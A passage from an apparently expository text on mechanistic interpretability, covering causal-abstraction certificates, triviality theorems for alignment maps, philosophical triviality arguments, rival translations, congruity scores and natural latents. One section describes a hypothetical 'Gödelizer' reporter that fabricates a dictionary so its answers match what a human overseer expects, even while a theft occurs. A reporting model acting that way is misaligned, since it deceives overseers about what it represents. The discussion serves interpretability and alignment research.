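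Researchers also look for failures by testing more interventions of a kind that has already failed. This finds counterexamples faster but makes the raw average too pessimistic. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each test by its probability under the stated population divided by its probability under the procedure that chose it. If the search doubles the chance of testing some intervention, each such test counts half as much. If at least half of the tests are still drawn from the original population, no weight can exceed 2.

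Asiaee applied these methods to simplified models of networks that classify handwritten digits, and to proposed mechanisms in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Some explanations received a certificate of high accuracy. In other cases, one method had seemed better than another, but the evidence didn't support the difference. The certificates apply to the stated inputs and interventions, so they don't rule out failures on other kinds of inputs.

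## Why unrestricted translations succeed for any network

A statistical certificate shows how well one alignment map does on a stated set of interventions, but not whether another map would have done as well for a different algorithm, or for a network that had learned nothing. If any translation is allowed, such a map usually exists. Logicians, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have each found a version of this result.

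### A model built out of names

Take a human theory $T$ with two axioms, that there is a diamond and that every diamond scratches some pane of glass:

$$\exists x\,\mathrm{Diamond}(x)\qquad \forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Diamond}(x)\to\exists y\,(\mathrm{Glass}(y)\wedge\mathrm{Scratches}(x,y))\big)$$

Arithmetic is about numbers, yet it can interpret this theory. By the arithmetized completeness theorem, which Lindström's short proof of Feferman's theorem used, arithmetic plus the statement "$T$ is consistent" interprets $T$ whenever a computer can list $T$'s axioms. The construction follows Leon Henkin's 1949 proof of Gödel's completeness theorem:

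1. For every condition $\varphi(x)$, add a new name $c_\varphi$ and the axiom "if anything satisfies $\varphi$, then $c_\varphi$ does". One of these axioms provides a name for a diamond, if there are any. Conditions that mention the new names get names too. None of this can make a consistent theory inconsistent.
2. List every sentence of the enlarged language and go down the list. Accept a sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and everything accepted so far. Otherwise accept its negation.
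3. Let the names be the objects. A name is a string of symbols, so a number can code it, and the domain formula is "x codes a name". Two names count as equal if the procedure accepts the sentence that equates them.
4. Translate each predicate by what the procedure accepts:

$$\mathrm{Diamond}^\tau(x):\quad\text{the procedure accepts the sentence “}x\text{ is a diamond”}$$

The translation of a sentence is then true exactly when the procedure accepts the sentence. For "not", this holds because the procedure accepts either a sentence or its negation, never both. For "there exists", it holds because of the names from step 1. Since the procedure accepts $T$'s axioms, their translations are theorems. No program can carry out step 2 in general, because checking consistency means ruling out every proof of a contradiction. But a translation only needs formulas, and a formula of arithmetic can express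 that no number codes such a proof.

The diamonds are now numbers, and scratching is a relation between numbers. The same method works if we replace "diamond" with "violin" and "glass" with "bow". Everything the translation contains about diamonds comes from $T$'s axioms, and arithmetic is used only to encode it.

The following application to networks is an extrapolation from the theorem. A looping network with unlimited steps and precision can add and multiply, so a theory of all its possible runs can interpret arithmetic. If that theory contains every true statement about those runs, it also proves a translation of "$T$ is consistent" for every consistent theory $T$ whose axioms a computer can list. It therefore interprets every such $T$, including theories that contradict each other.

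A feed-forward network's theory can't interpret arithmetic, so this argument doesn't apply to it. But the two diamond axioms have a model with just one diamond and one pane of glass. If we let 0 be the diamond and 1 be the glass, and translate "x scratches y" as "x is 0 and y is 1", then any theory that includes the laws of real arithmetic proves both translated axioms, whatever the network's weights are.

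### Newman's objection, Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers met the same problem in the 1920s. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing. In logic, a relation can be any list of pairs. So if the world contains enough things, we can find a relation among them with whatever structure we choose, and on Russell's view we would know only how many things there are.

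Newman considered the reply that Russell meant real relations, not ones that somebody makes up by listing pairs. But then we would need to know which relations are real, which goes beyond knowing structure. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

Relative interpretation partly avoids Newman's objection because a formula must define each relation. There are as many complex numbers as real numbers, so some relation on the complex numbers has the structure of the order on the reals. But no formula in the language of fields defines such a relation, which is why the theory of algebraically closed fields can't interpret the theory of real closed fields. This defense is weak when the human theory has a finite model, since a formula can list the related pairs, or when the network theory can interpret arithmetic.

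Hilary Putnam applied this sort of argument to computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a rock passes through four distinct physical states, $r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4$, in four minutes, and a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. If we define A as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and B as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. John Searle argued similarly in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

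Putnam's grouping covers only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done with a different input. It also treats the rock's whole state as a single unit. David Chalmers proposed in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if separate parts of the system correspond to separate parts of the computation's state, with matching causal relations among them. Causal abstraction includes both causal and counterfactual requirements, and Geiger and colleagues note that philosophers have presumed such requirements would defeat the triviality arguments.

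### Dictionaries made to order

Alignment researchers worry that training could produce a reporter that works like Henkin's procedure. It would work out what the human teacher would say about a run, then construct a dictionary that makes those answers true of the predictor's state. They have called such a reporter a *Gödelizer*, after Gödel's completeness theorem.

Suppose a screen in front of the vault's camera would lead the teacher to say "the diamond is on the pedestal", and the predictor's state is the list (0.3, −1.2, 4.0). The Gödelizer assigns "diamond" to the first number and "pedestal" to the second, and defines "on" to hold of that pair. The sentence is then true of the predictor's state, even if the predictor correctly represents the theft.

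The simplest human simulator breaks Tarski's rule for "not", but a Gödelizer obeys all four rules. So a training method that could guarantee a genuine dictionary would not exclude it. We could also require one dictionary for all runs, but definition by cases gets around this, as it did in the proof of Feferman's theorem. If two runs put the predictor into the states $s_1$ and $s_2$, one formula covers both:

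$$\mathrm{On}^\tau(x,y):\quad\big(\text{state}=s_1\wedge \mathrm{On}_1(x,y)\big)\vee\big(\text{state}=s_2\wedge \mathrm{On}_2(x,y)\big)$$

This works for any number of runs, provided that each run leads to a different state.

It is unclear whether training would produce a Gödelizer. A reporter that has already predicted the teacher's answer gains nothing by building a dictionary to match it, so training seems more likely to produce a plain human simulator. But a reporter might learn to build matching dictionaries without first predicting the answers.

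### The theorem for causal abstraction

Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for causal abstraction, which also depends on distinct states and a free choice of what to do with them. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could appear one after another in an endless list, as texts and digital images could.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
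- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to have a separate neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same output as the algorithm on every input.

Under these assumptions, some invertible alignment map makes every interchange intervention on the network match the corresponding one on the algorithm. This includes interventions on several variables at once. The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to those that compute the same function as the network.

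Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail for language models, because some final layers can't make every token the top prediction, but this seems to be rare in practice.

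We can carry out the proof by hand on the small "and" network, which stores its two inputs along rotated directions and answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is more than 1.8. Let us make it implement a strange algorithm that also computes "and":

$$W=[x_1=x_2]\qquad C=W\wedge x_1$$

First, we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let the alignment map send the hidden state for input $i$ to the pair $(i,i)$. Each coordinate alone identifies the input. The first coordinate will stand for $W$, and the second is spare.

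An interchange that copies the first coordinate from source $j$ into base $i$ gives the pair $(j,i)$. When $i$ and $j$ differ, no input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it corresponds to. We choose an unused hidden state that makes the network's output match the algorithm's output under the same interchange.

For example, let the base be (1, 0) and the source (0, 0). Copying gives the pair (1, 3). $W$ is 1 on the source and $x_1$ is 1 on the base, so the algorithm outputs "true". We therefore match (1, 3) with the hidden state (10, 10), whose sum is 20. If the source is instead (0, 1), the pair is (2, 3) and the algorithm outputs "false", so we might choose (−10, 0). The algorithm outputs "true" for three of the twelve mixed pairs and "false" for the other nine. Once we have chosen a matching hidden state for each of the twelve, the interchange intervention accuracy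 (IIA) is 100% on all 16 combinations of base and source.

The general proof does this layer by layer, for possibly infinite sets of inputs. Countably many inputs and interventions produce only countably many hidden states, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so a single coordinate can still identify each state. Because a network's output changes continuously with its hidden state, every state that gives a certain answer has uncountably many neighbors that give the same answer, so there is always an unused one to choose.

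The alignment map computed what the strange algorithm would output and then put the network into a state that produces that output, so the result did not depend on how the network computes "and".

### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues compared using individual neurons with no alignment map, using linear maps, and using *reversible residual networks* (RevNets), which are neural networks that can also run backwards. A RevNet with more or wider layers can express a more complicated map.

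The first experiment used the picture task, with each of the four objects represented as a list of four numbers. A network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons solved it with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the IIA for the two-comparison algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were available only in the earlier layers. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so where the comparisons appeared to be available depended on the choice of map.

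They then tested networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80%, while guessing would score about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because they don't solve the task. The maps could do well anyway because every test included an intervention, which lets the map influence the hidden state from which the network continues.

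A third algorithm stores a copy of the first object and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This is the only algorithm that fits Geiger and colleagues' statement that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the mappings that the theorem guarantees. Even here, a RevNet scored over 99% on its training data when it had just 1,000 examples, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55%, even on the training data.

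Inputs that agreed on both comparisons had distinct hidden states, but some of these states were very close together. In the first layer, the smallest distance between two of them was about 0.0006, compared with 0.011 for inputs that disagreed on a comparison. The information about the first object was probably present, but the RevNet seems to have been too small to extract it for so many inputs.

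The other main experiment used language models and a task called *indirect object identification*. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But models of every size could be aligned with the algorithm perfectly when their weights were random, so a high IIA with a powerful map is poor evidence that a model has learned anything. After training, the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters could still be aligned with the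 algorithm, though less well than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models bunch together in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to reach.

The results are more encouraging for the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer RevNets reached perfect scores only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. So although one high score may mean little, simpler maps could achieve high scores as the model learned.

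### Allowing only linear maps

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the strange algorithm in the "and" network. The source (0, 0) has the hidden state (0, 0), so any rotated coordinate that we copy from it is 0. The base (1, 0) has the hidden state (0.94, 0.34), which has length 1. Setting one of its rotated coordinates to 0 can't make it longer, so its two entries still add up to at most $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Under any rotation, the network therefore outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true".

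Later layers can easily read linearly stored information, which is some reason to expect networks to store variables that way. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encode a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size.

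But if we assume linear storage, we can't use the results to find out whether storage is linear, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. In the Pythia experiment, the linear maps' scores followed the model's performance more closely than the RevNets' scores did. This makes the linear assumption attractive, but they could not turn the intuition into an argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves.

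Linear maps also have a lot of freedom in large networks. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates, the size of a hidden state in Llama-2-7B, has about 8.4 million adjustable angles. A linear condition on 4,096 numbers can divide 4,097 typical points into any two groups, so with a few thousand examples it can fit an arbitrary concept. Restricting translations to linear maps becomes meaningful when there are far more examples than coordinates.

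In logical terms, allowing only linear maps means allowing only certain formulas in a translation. Whether a translation succeeds therefore depends on the vocabulary of the human theory, as it did for the Othello network.

### Charging for complexity

We could penalize complicated maps instead of forbidding them. For the "and" network, the map that reveals the two inputs is a rotation, described by a single angle. The map for the strange algorithm needs a list of twelve choices. With $n$ inputs and one variable, such a list has $n^2-n$ entries, or 999,000 for 1,000 inputs. Any reasonable penalty on length would favor the rotation.

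Researchers must decide how much added complexity an improvement in accuracy justifies. Those who use probes have had the same debate, since a powerful enough probe can memorize its labels. Sutter and colleagues list proposals to control for how much a probe can memorize, to measure the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and to score a probe by the length of the description it needs. None of these settled the debate. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss what the network represents, but unrestricted maps succeed regardless of what it represents.

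Penalizing length can also favor the wrong translation. The translation that builds a model out of names is short, because it needs only a fixed recipe and a list of the human theory's axioms. The intended dictionary might need a long formula for every word, just as the definition of a large object in the Game of Life lists all of its cells. Penalizing computing time instead might not solve this. No program can carry out the full construction, but a Gödelizer needs to satisfy only the few sentences that the teacher would say about one run, and it could do that quickly.

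### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm under an unrestricted map, because the right map lets someone intervene on the network and get whatever result the algorithm predicts. But they expect a good explanation to predict what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after more training.

Suppose a child solves the picture task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results, they should also succeed with arrows if they can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the original test didn't measure a general ability to compare. Likewise, an alignment map that works only on the pictures used to fit it gives us no basis for predictions about arrows.

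Some experiments support this requirement. Sutter and colleagues trained the map for Juana and Kristi's task on one set of names and tested it on a different set, and the IIA on the test set was low. Geiger and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, who found that locating causal variables with linear maps helps predict how a model will behave on variants of a task. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the currency might be Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

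The existence of a perfect map does not answer this objection, because the map in the proof requires complete information about the network and its possible inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as an extreme form of overfitting.

It is harder to say how different the new inputs must be. The maps for random Pythia models scored perfectly on test examples they had not seen in training, so ordinary held-out data did not expose them. New names did in that experiment, but they might not always. In a random network with distinct hidden states, a map could recover the names from the hidden state, work out their order, and choose a state that gives the right answer. This would also work for new names, because the map itself would contain the rule. Testing on new inputs rules out lookup tables, but we also need a limit on what the map may compute to rule out one that performs the algorithm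 itself.

### Testing the scores on systems with known explanations

Even with a legitimate map, a score might not detect that an explanation is wrong. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) checked this by testing more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems that have accepted explanations. The systems included a gas, a population of predators and prey, a transistor circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. The team built each map by hand, then created invalid versions by altering the system, the explanation or the map. To count as good, a measure had to give a valid explanation a rescaled error of at most 0.10 and an invalid one at least 0.15.

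Measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating valid from invalid explanations. Measures that compared only outputs, sensitivity to inputs or stored information were unreliable, and some assigned high errors to valid explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also designed six small failures that are hard to notice, and ran each test 100 times. In one, the system computes $m=2x$ and then $z=m+3$, while the false explanation says

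$$m=3x\qquad z=\tfrac23m+3$$

The system and the false explanation both give $z=2x+3$. We can't distinguish them by their outputs under an interchange intervention, because copying $m$ from a source input $x'$ makes both give $2x'+3$. But if we set $m$ to 6 directly, the system gives 9 and the false explanation gives 7.

IIA detected only two of the six failures, but the version used in the study seems to differ from the usual one. One of the two detected failures was an explanation that is wrong only for an internal value that no input produces. Interchange interventions, as defined earlier, never use such values, so they should miss this failure. They should also detect an explanation in which $m$ wrongly has no effect on the output, but IIA missed this failure in the study.

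Méloux and colleagues propose a different score, the *causal abstraction error* (CAE). In the notation used for exact transformations, it is the average mismatch

$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),\;\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))\big)\Big]$$

over randomly chosen interventions $i$, where $D$ measures how far apart two results are. Unlike IIA, it can compare internal variables as well as outputs. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they really have no effect. CAE detected all six failures. Without the check on omitted parts, it missed two, including a hidden backup route to the output that stayed inactive until someone disturbed it.

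For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation almost every time. Rare errors took more interventions to detect. The compiled transformer ranked the tokens in a list by size, and the invalid explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, which happens in one of every $\ell$ lists of length $\ell$. Reaching a 95% chance of detection took roughly $2.5\ell$ interventions. By this estimate, the number of interventions needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network.

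These tests assume that the map is honest. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE doesn't by itself exclude a map that someone has made complicated enough to pass. The check on omitted parts may not exclude such a map either. The strange algorithm for "and" leaves out the spare coordinate, and changing that coordinate can change the network's answer, but the same is true of the units $k_1,\dots,k_4$ in the honest alignment of the picture network, which carry the two comparisons to the output. In most of their benchmark systems, Méloux and colleagues exempt such parts from the check by declaring them internal, and someone defending the strange algorithm could declare the spare coordinate internal too.

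## Choosing among rival translations

Suppose researchers agreed on how much an alignment map may compute and how many new inputs it must handle, and these criteria excluded maps that can fit any network. Several translations of one human theory could still meet them. Some would differ only in their labels, which may not matter. Others would assign different meanings to the same network state.

### Symmetry and stand-ins

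The number −1 has two complex square roots, $i$ and $-i$, and nothing algebraic tells them apart. Complex conjugation swaps them and preserves every sum and product. For example,

$$(2+i)(3+i)=5+5i\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2-i)(3-i)=5-5i$$

So any formula about addition and multiplication that is true of $i$ is also true of $-i$. If Tess and Sam used "$i$" for different roots, they would agree on every sentence of algebra, so no calculation would reveal the difference.

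The same thing happens when we translate complex numbers into pairs of real numbers. The name $i$ can become (0, 1) or (0, −1), and both choices turn every theorem into a theorem. Adding axioms doesn't help us choose, because every algebraic truth about $i$ is also true of $-i$.

The circuit for the picture task has a similar symmetry. Its last step is $C=[B_1=B_2]$, and $C stays the same if we swap 0 and 1 in both $B_1$ and $B_2$, so this law alone can't determine whether 1 means "same" or "different". The law $B_1=[A_1=A_2]$ does, because it connects $B_1$ to the pictures.

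The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a more general argument that needs no symmetry. Choose a *proxy function* $f$, which assigns each object a different stand-in. Then reinterpret every predicate $P$ so that it holds of a stand-in exactly when the old predicate held of the original:

$$P^f(f(x))\leftrightarrow P(x)$$

With numbers, we can let $f(x)=x+1$, so that 1 stands in for 0, 2 stands in for 1, and so on. "x plus y is z" then becomes $x+y=z+1$. Every truth of arithmetic stays true under this translation. For example, $2+3=5$ becomes $3+4=6+1$, because 3, 4 and 6 stand in for 2, 3 and 5.

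One of Quine's examples replaces each physical object with the rest of the universe. "Diamond" then applies to the universe minus a diamond, and "is in" applies to two such remainders when the object missing from the first is in the object missing from the second. "The diamond is in the vault" is still true in exactly the same circumstances. Quine concluded that evidence about which sentences are true can't determine what their words refer to.

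If a reporter used Quine's stand-ins for every word, all its answers would still be right, so this indeterminacy is harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the diamond is safe. Translating "diamond" as "whatever is pressing on the plate" is harmful because, once a thief leaves a plastic copy, it changes which sentences are true.

Some rivals fall between these cases. An unlabeled model of the solar system could be mistaken for the old planetary model of an atom, because in both, light bodies orbit a heavy one that attracts them with a force that falls with the square of the distance. The two match only because the model omits so much, and adding a fact about size or temperature would distinguish them. A network's training history might also help, since knowing which data a part of the network first responded to would give researchers evidence about its meaning that the finished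 network might not contain.

### Counting the explanations of one network

Experiments on very small networks give an idea of how many rivals to expect. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports a search for explanations of a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could list all its *circuits*, the subsets of neurons and connections that link the inputs to the output. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own.

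They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in a circuit. One neuron can fit several gates. Suppose its activations are as follows:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 |

If we count activations above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". With a threshold of 1 it copies the first input, and with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "and". The search went through the network layer by layer and dropped a choice of gates when no gate fitted a later neuron. An average of 535.8 complete assignments remained for each circuit, or 45,543 in total.

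The researchers also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR can be "one or the other, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first":

$$(x\vee y)\wedge\neg(x\wedge y)\qquad\qquad(x\wedge\neg y)\vee(\neg x\wedge y)$$

The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR that produce the same output through different intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

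Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. The true counts are higher, because the search skipped the densest circuits and never spread one gate over several neurons.

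The number of valid circuits fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, though only up to about four gates. Large networks learn far more tasks than that, so this is mildly encouraging. But a bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. The paper also questions whether it is reasonable to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. One reply is that we don't need a unique explanation if the one we have lets us predict and control the network.

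These counts don't show how many of the rivals matter. The paper treats the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, even though both might give the same answer to every question about the network. To tell which rivals matter, we need a criterion for when two translations are the same.

### When two translations are the same

Logicians have several such criteria. Let $K$ and $K'$ be two interpretations of a theory $T$ in a theory $S$. Friedman and Visser list five senses in which they can be the same, from strictest to loosest:

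- **Equality.** $S$ proves that $K$ and $K'$ use the same objects and that each predicate holds of the same ones.
- **Definable isomorphism.** A formula of $S$ matches the objects of $K$ one-to-one with those of $K'$, and $S$ proves that the same predicates hold of matching objects.
- **Isomorphism.** Every model of $S$ has such a matching, but there may be no formula that defines it.
- **Elementary equivalence.** For every sentence $\varphi$ of $T$'s language, $S$ proves that its two translations are equivalent.
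- **No condition.** Any two interpretations of $T$ in $S$ count as the same.

Each criterion for when two translations are the same also gives a relation between theories. Two theories are related if each can be translated into the other so that translating there and back, starting from either theory, is the same by that criterion as the identity translation. Equality gives definitional equivalence, and definable isomorphism gives bi-interpretability. If nothing is required of the round trips, the relation is mutual interpretability.

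Definable isomorphism works well for harmless rival translations. The formula "$c=a$ and $d=-b$" matches each pair $(a,b)$ with a pair $(c,d)$, so it links the translation of $i$ as (0, 1) with its translation as (0, −1). The formula $y=x+1$ links ordinary arithmetic with Quine-style arithmetic that starts from 1.

It also separates some translations that really differ. Suppose we translate "x comes before y" into the theory of the natural numbers, either as "x is smaller than y" or as "x is larger than y". Both satisfy the axioms of strict order. But "something comes before everything else" is true under the first translation and false under the second, so the two translations aren't even elementarily equivalent. In the integers, though, the formula $y=-x$ defines an isomorphism between the two orders. Whether two translations are the same therefore depends on the theory we translate into.

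For the purpose of finding concepts in networks, however, definable isomorphism can be too generous. Consider the numbers two, seven, eight and nine, and recall that "has a name that comes later in the alphabet" is also a strict order:

| Position | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By size | two | seven | eight | nine |
| By name, from the end of the alphabet | two | seven | nine | eight |

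A formula can match the numbers in each column, pairing eight with nine and nine with eight. The two orders are therefore the same translation by the logician's criterion, even though a network that used the second would wrongly swap eight and nine.

We can fix this by adding the names "eight" and "nine" to the human theory and requiring both translations to assign them to the right numbers. The matching formula then has to match eight with eight, and it no longer preserves the order. In an experiment, labeled examples serve the same purpose as these names, as the link to the pictures did for $B_1$. Applying the criterion to networks extrapolates from the logic, but it suggests that we can reasonably count two translations as the same if a definable isomorphism links them and keeps fixed everything that people can point to.

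### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an algorithm, without first working out what it is. They define two algorithms as equivalent if the same networks implement them. More exactly, let $I(A)$ be the set of networks that have $A$ as a causal abstraction under some permitted class of maps, and let $d$ measure how far apart two networks' internal values are. The distance between two algorithms is then

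$$\max\Big(\sup_{F\in I(A_1)}\,\inf_{G\in I(A_2)}d(F,G),\;\;\sup_{G\in I(A_2)}\,\inf_{F\in I(A_1)}d(F,G)\Big)$$

For each network that implements one algorithm, we find the nearest network that implements the other, and we report the largest of these distances. If networks were points on a line, the sets {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 5} would be 3 apart, because 5 is 3 away from 2, the nearest point in the other set.

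A similar definition in logic would be very weak. The closest counterpart to a network that implements an algorithm is a theory that interprets $T$, so the definition would treat $T_1$ and $T_2$ as equivalent when every theory that interprets one also interprets the other. Since every theory interprets itself, $T_1$ and $T_2$ must then interpret each other. The definition is therefore just mutual interpretability, under which Peano arithmetic is equivalent to Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

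Sun and Toneva prove that their own definition would become trivial in a similar way without a fixed level of detail. Any two networks with the same outputs share an abstraction consisting of only the input and the output. They also share a more detailed version, a larger network that runs both side by side and averages their outputs. Sun and Toneva therefore fix the variables and the permitted maps in advance, so their method still depends on which maps they permit.

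Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so in practice they use an approximation:

1. Make a variant of network 1 by disturbing parts that don't affect its answers.
2. Check whether network 1's hidden states are closer to the variant's or to network 2's, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other with less error.
3. Repeat this many times, and do the same starting from network 2.

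If the networks share an algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a *congruity* score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for repeated numbers, and trained 100 networks to implement each one. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and one that looks for repeats, so the score also reflected how similar two algorithms were.

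The second test used a task like the one with Juana and Kristi, in which a model has to name the right person. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes solve it with one circuit and GPT-2 models with another. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but it is weaker evidence than the first test because models in one family also share their training data and much of their design, which could make their hidden states similar even if their algorithms differed.

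In a third test, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it labels parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all words and punctuation. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

A score like this can support the claim that two networks share an algorithm, but it doesn't show what the algorithm is, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge. Computing the score also requires access to both systems' hidden states, which we don't have for humans.

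### Natural latents

Another approach is to look for concepts that any good model of the world would have to contain. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from a problem Quine made famous: two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They ask when one person's concepts are nevertheless sure to have a translation in another's.

Suppose Alice and Bob both predict two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assign them the same probabilities. Each also uses a hidden variable, or *latent*, to explain why the observations are related. Two conditions are important:

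- **Mediation.** A latent $M$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if they are independent once we know $M$. For example, two rolls of a loaded die are independent once we know how the die is loaded.
- **Redundancy.** A latent $\Lambda$ is redundant if we can compute it from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. For example, we can tell the color of a bicycle from either of two small patches of a photograph.

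A *natural latent* is a variable that we can estimate from any of several parts of a system, and that makes those parts independent once we know it. The temperature of a gas in a container comes close, because we can estimate it from any large enough region, and distant regions are nearly independent once we know it.

The main theorem is that if $M$ mediates and $\Lambda$ is redundant, then $M$ determines $\Lambda$. The exact case has a short proof when $\Lambda$ has separate values, such as "yes" and "no". Redundancy means that

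$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Fix a value $m$ of $M$ and a value $\lambda$ of $\Lambda$. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $m$, so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Therefore

$$P(\Lambda=\lambda\mid m)=P\big(f_1(X_1)=\lambda\mid m\big)\,P\big(f_2(X_2)=\lambda\mid m\big)=P(\Lambda=\lambda\mid m)^2$$

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so once we know $m$, each value of $\Lambda$ is either certain or impossible.

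To see this at work, let $s$, $a$ and $b$ be separate coin flips, and let

$$X_1=(s,a)\qquad X_2=(s,b)$$

Both observations contain the signal $s$, and each adds its own noise. We can compute $s$ from either observation, and the two observations are independent given $s$, so $s$ is a natural latent. Bob might instead use the latent $(s,a)$, which also mediates between the observations. This latent determines $s$, as the theorem requires.

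Suppose Bob uses a latent that matches $s$ only 90% of the time. When this latent is 1, the probability that both observations contain $s=1$ is 0.9, because both always contain the same value of $s$. If the observations were independent given the latent, the probability would be $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. So this latent doesn't mediate between the observations, and it can't fully explain them.

Alice can therefore compute a natural latent from any latent Bob might use, as long as his mediates. Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents have this property. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since nothing is left to explain about $X_1$ once we know it, or he could use $X_2$. If Alice can compute her latent from either one alone, it is redundant by definition.

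Like an interpretation, the guarantee goes in one direction. Alice can compute $s$ from Bob's $(s,a)$, but nobody can recover $a$ from $s$ alone. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, but their labels may still differ because "not $s$" is as natural as $s$. Natural latents therefore don't break the symmetry between $i$ and $-i$.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real observations rarely satisfy either condition exactly. The approximate theorem measures the errors in bits, where one bit is our uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Let $H(\Lambda\mid M)$ be the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains once we know $M$, and let $I(X_1;X_2\mid M)$ be the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still carry about each other once we know $M$. Then

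$$H(\Lambda\mid M)\;\le\;I(X_1;X_2\mid M)+H(\Lambda\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$$

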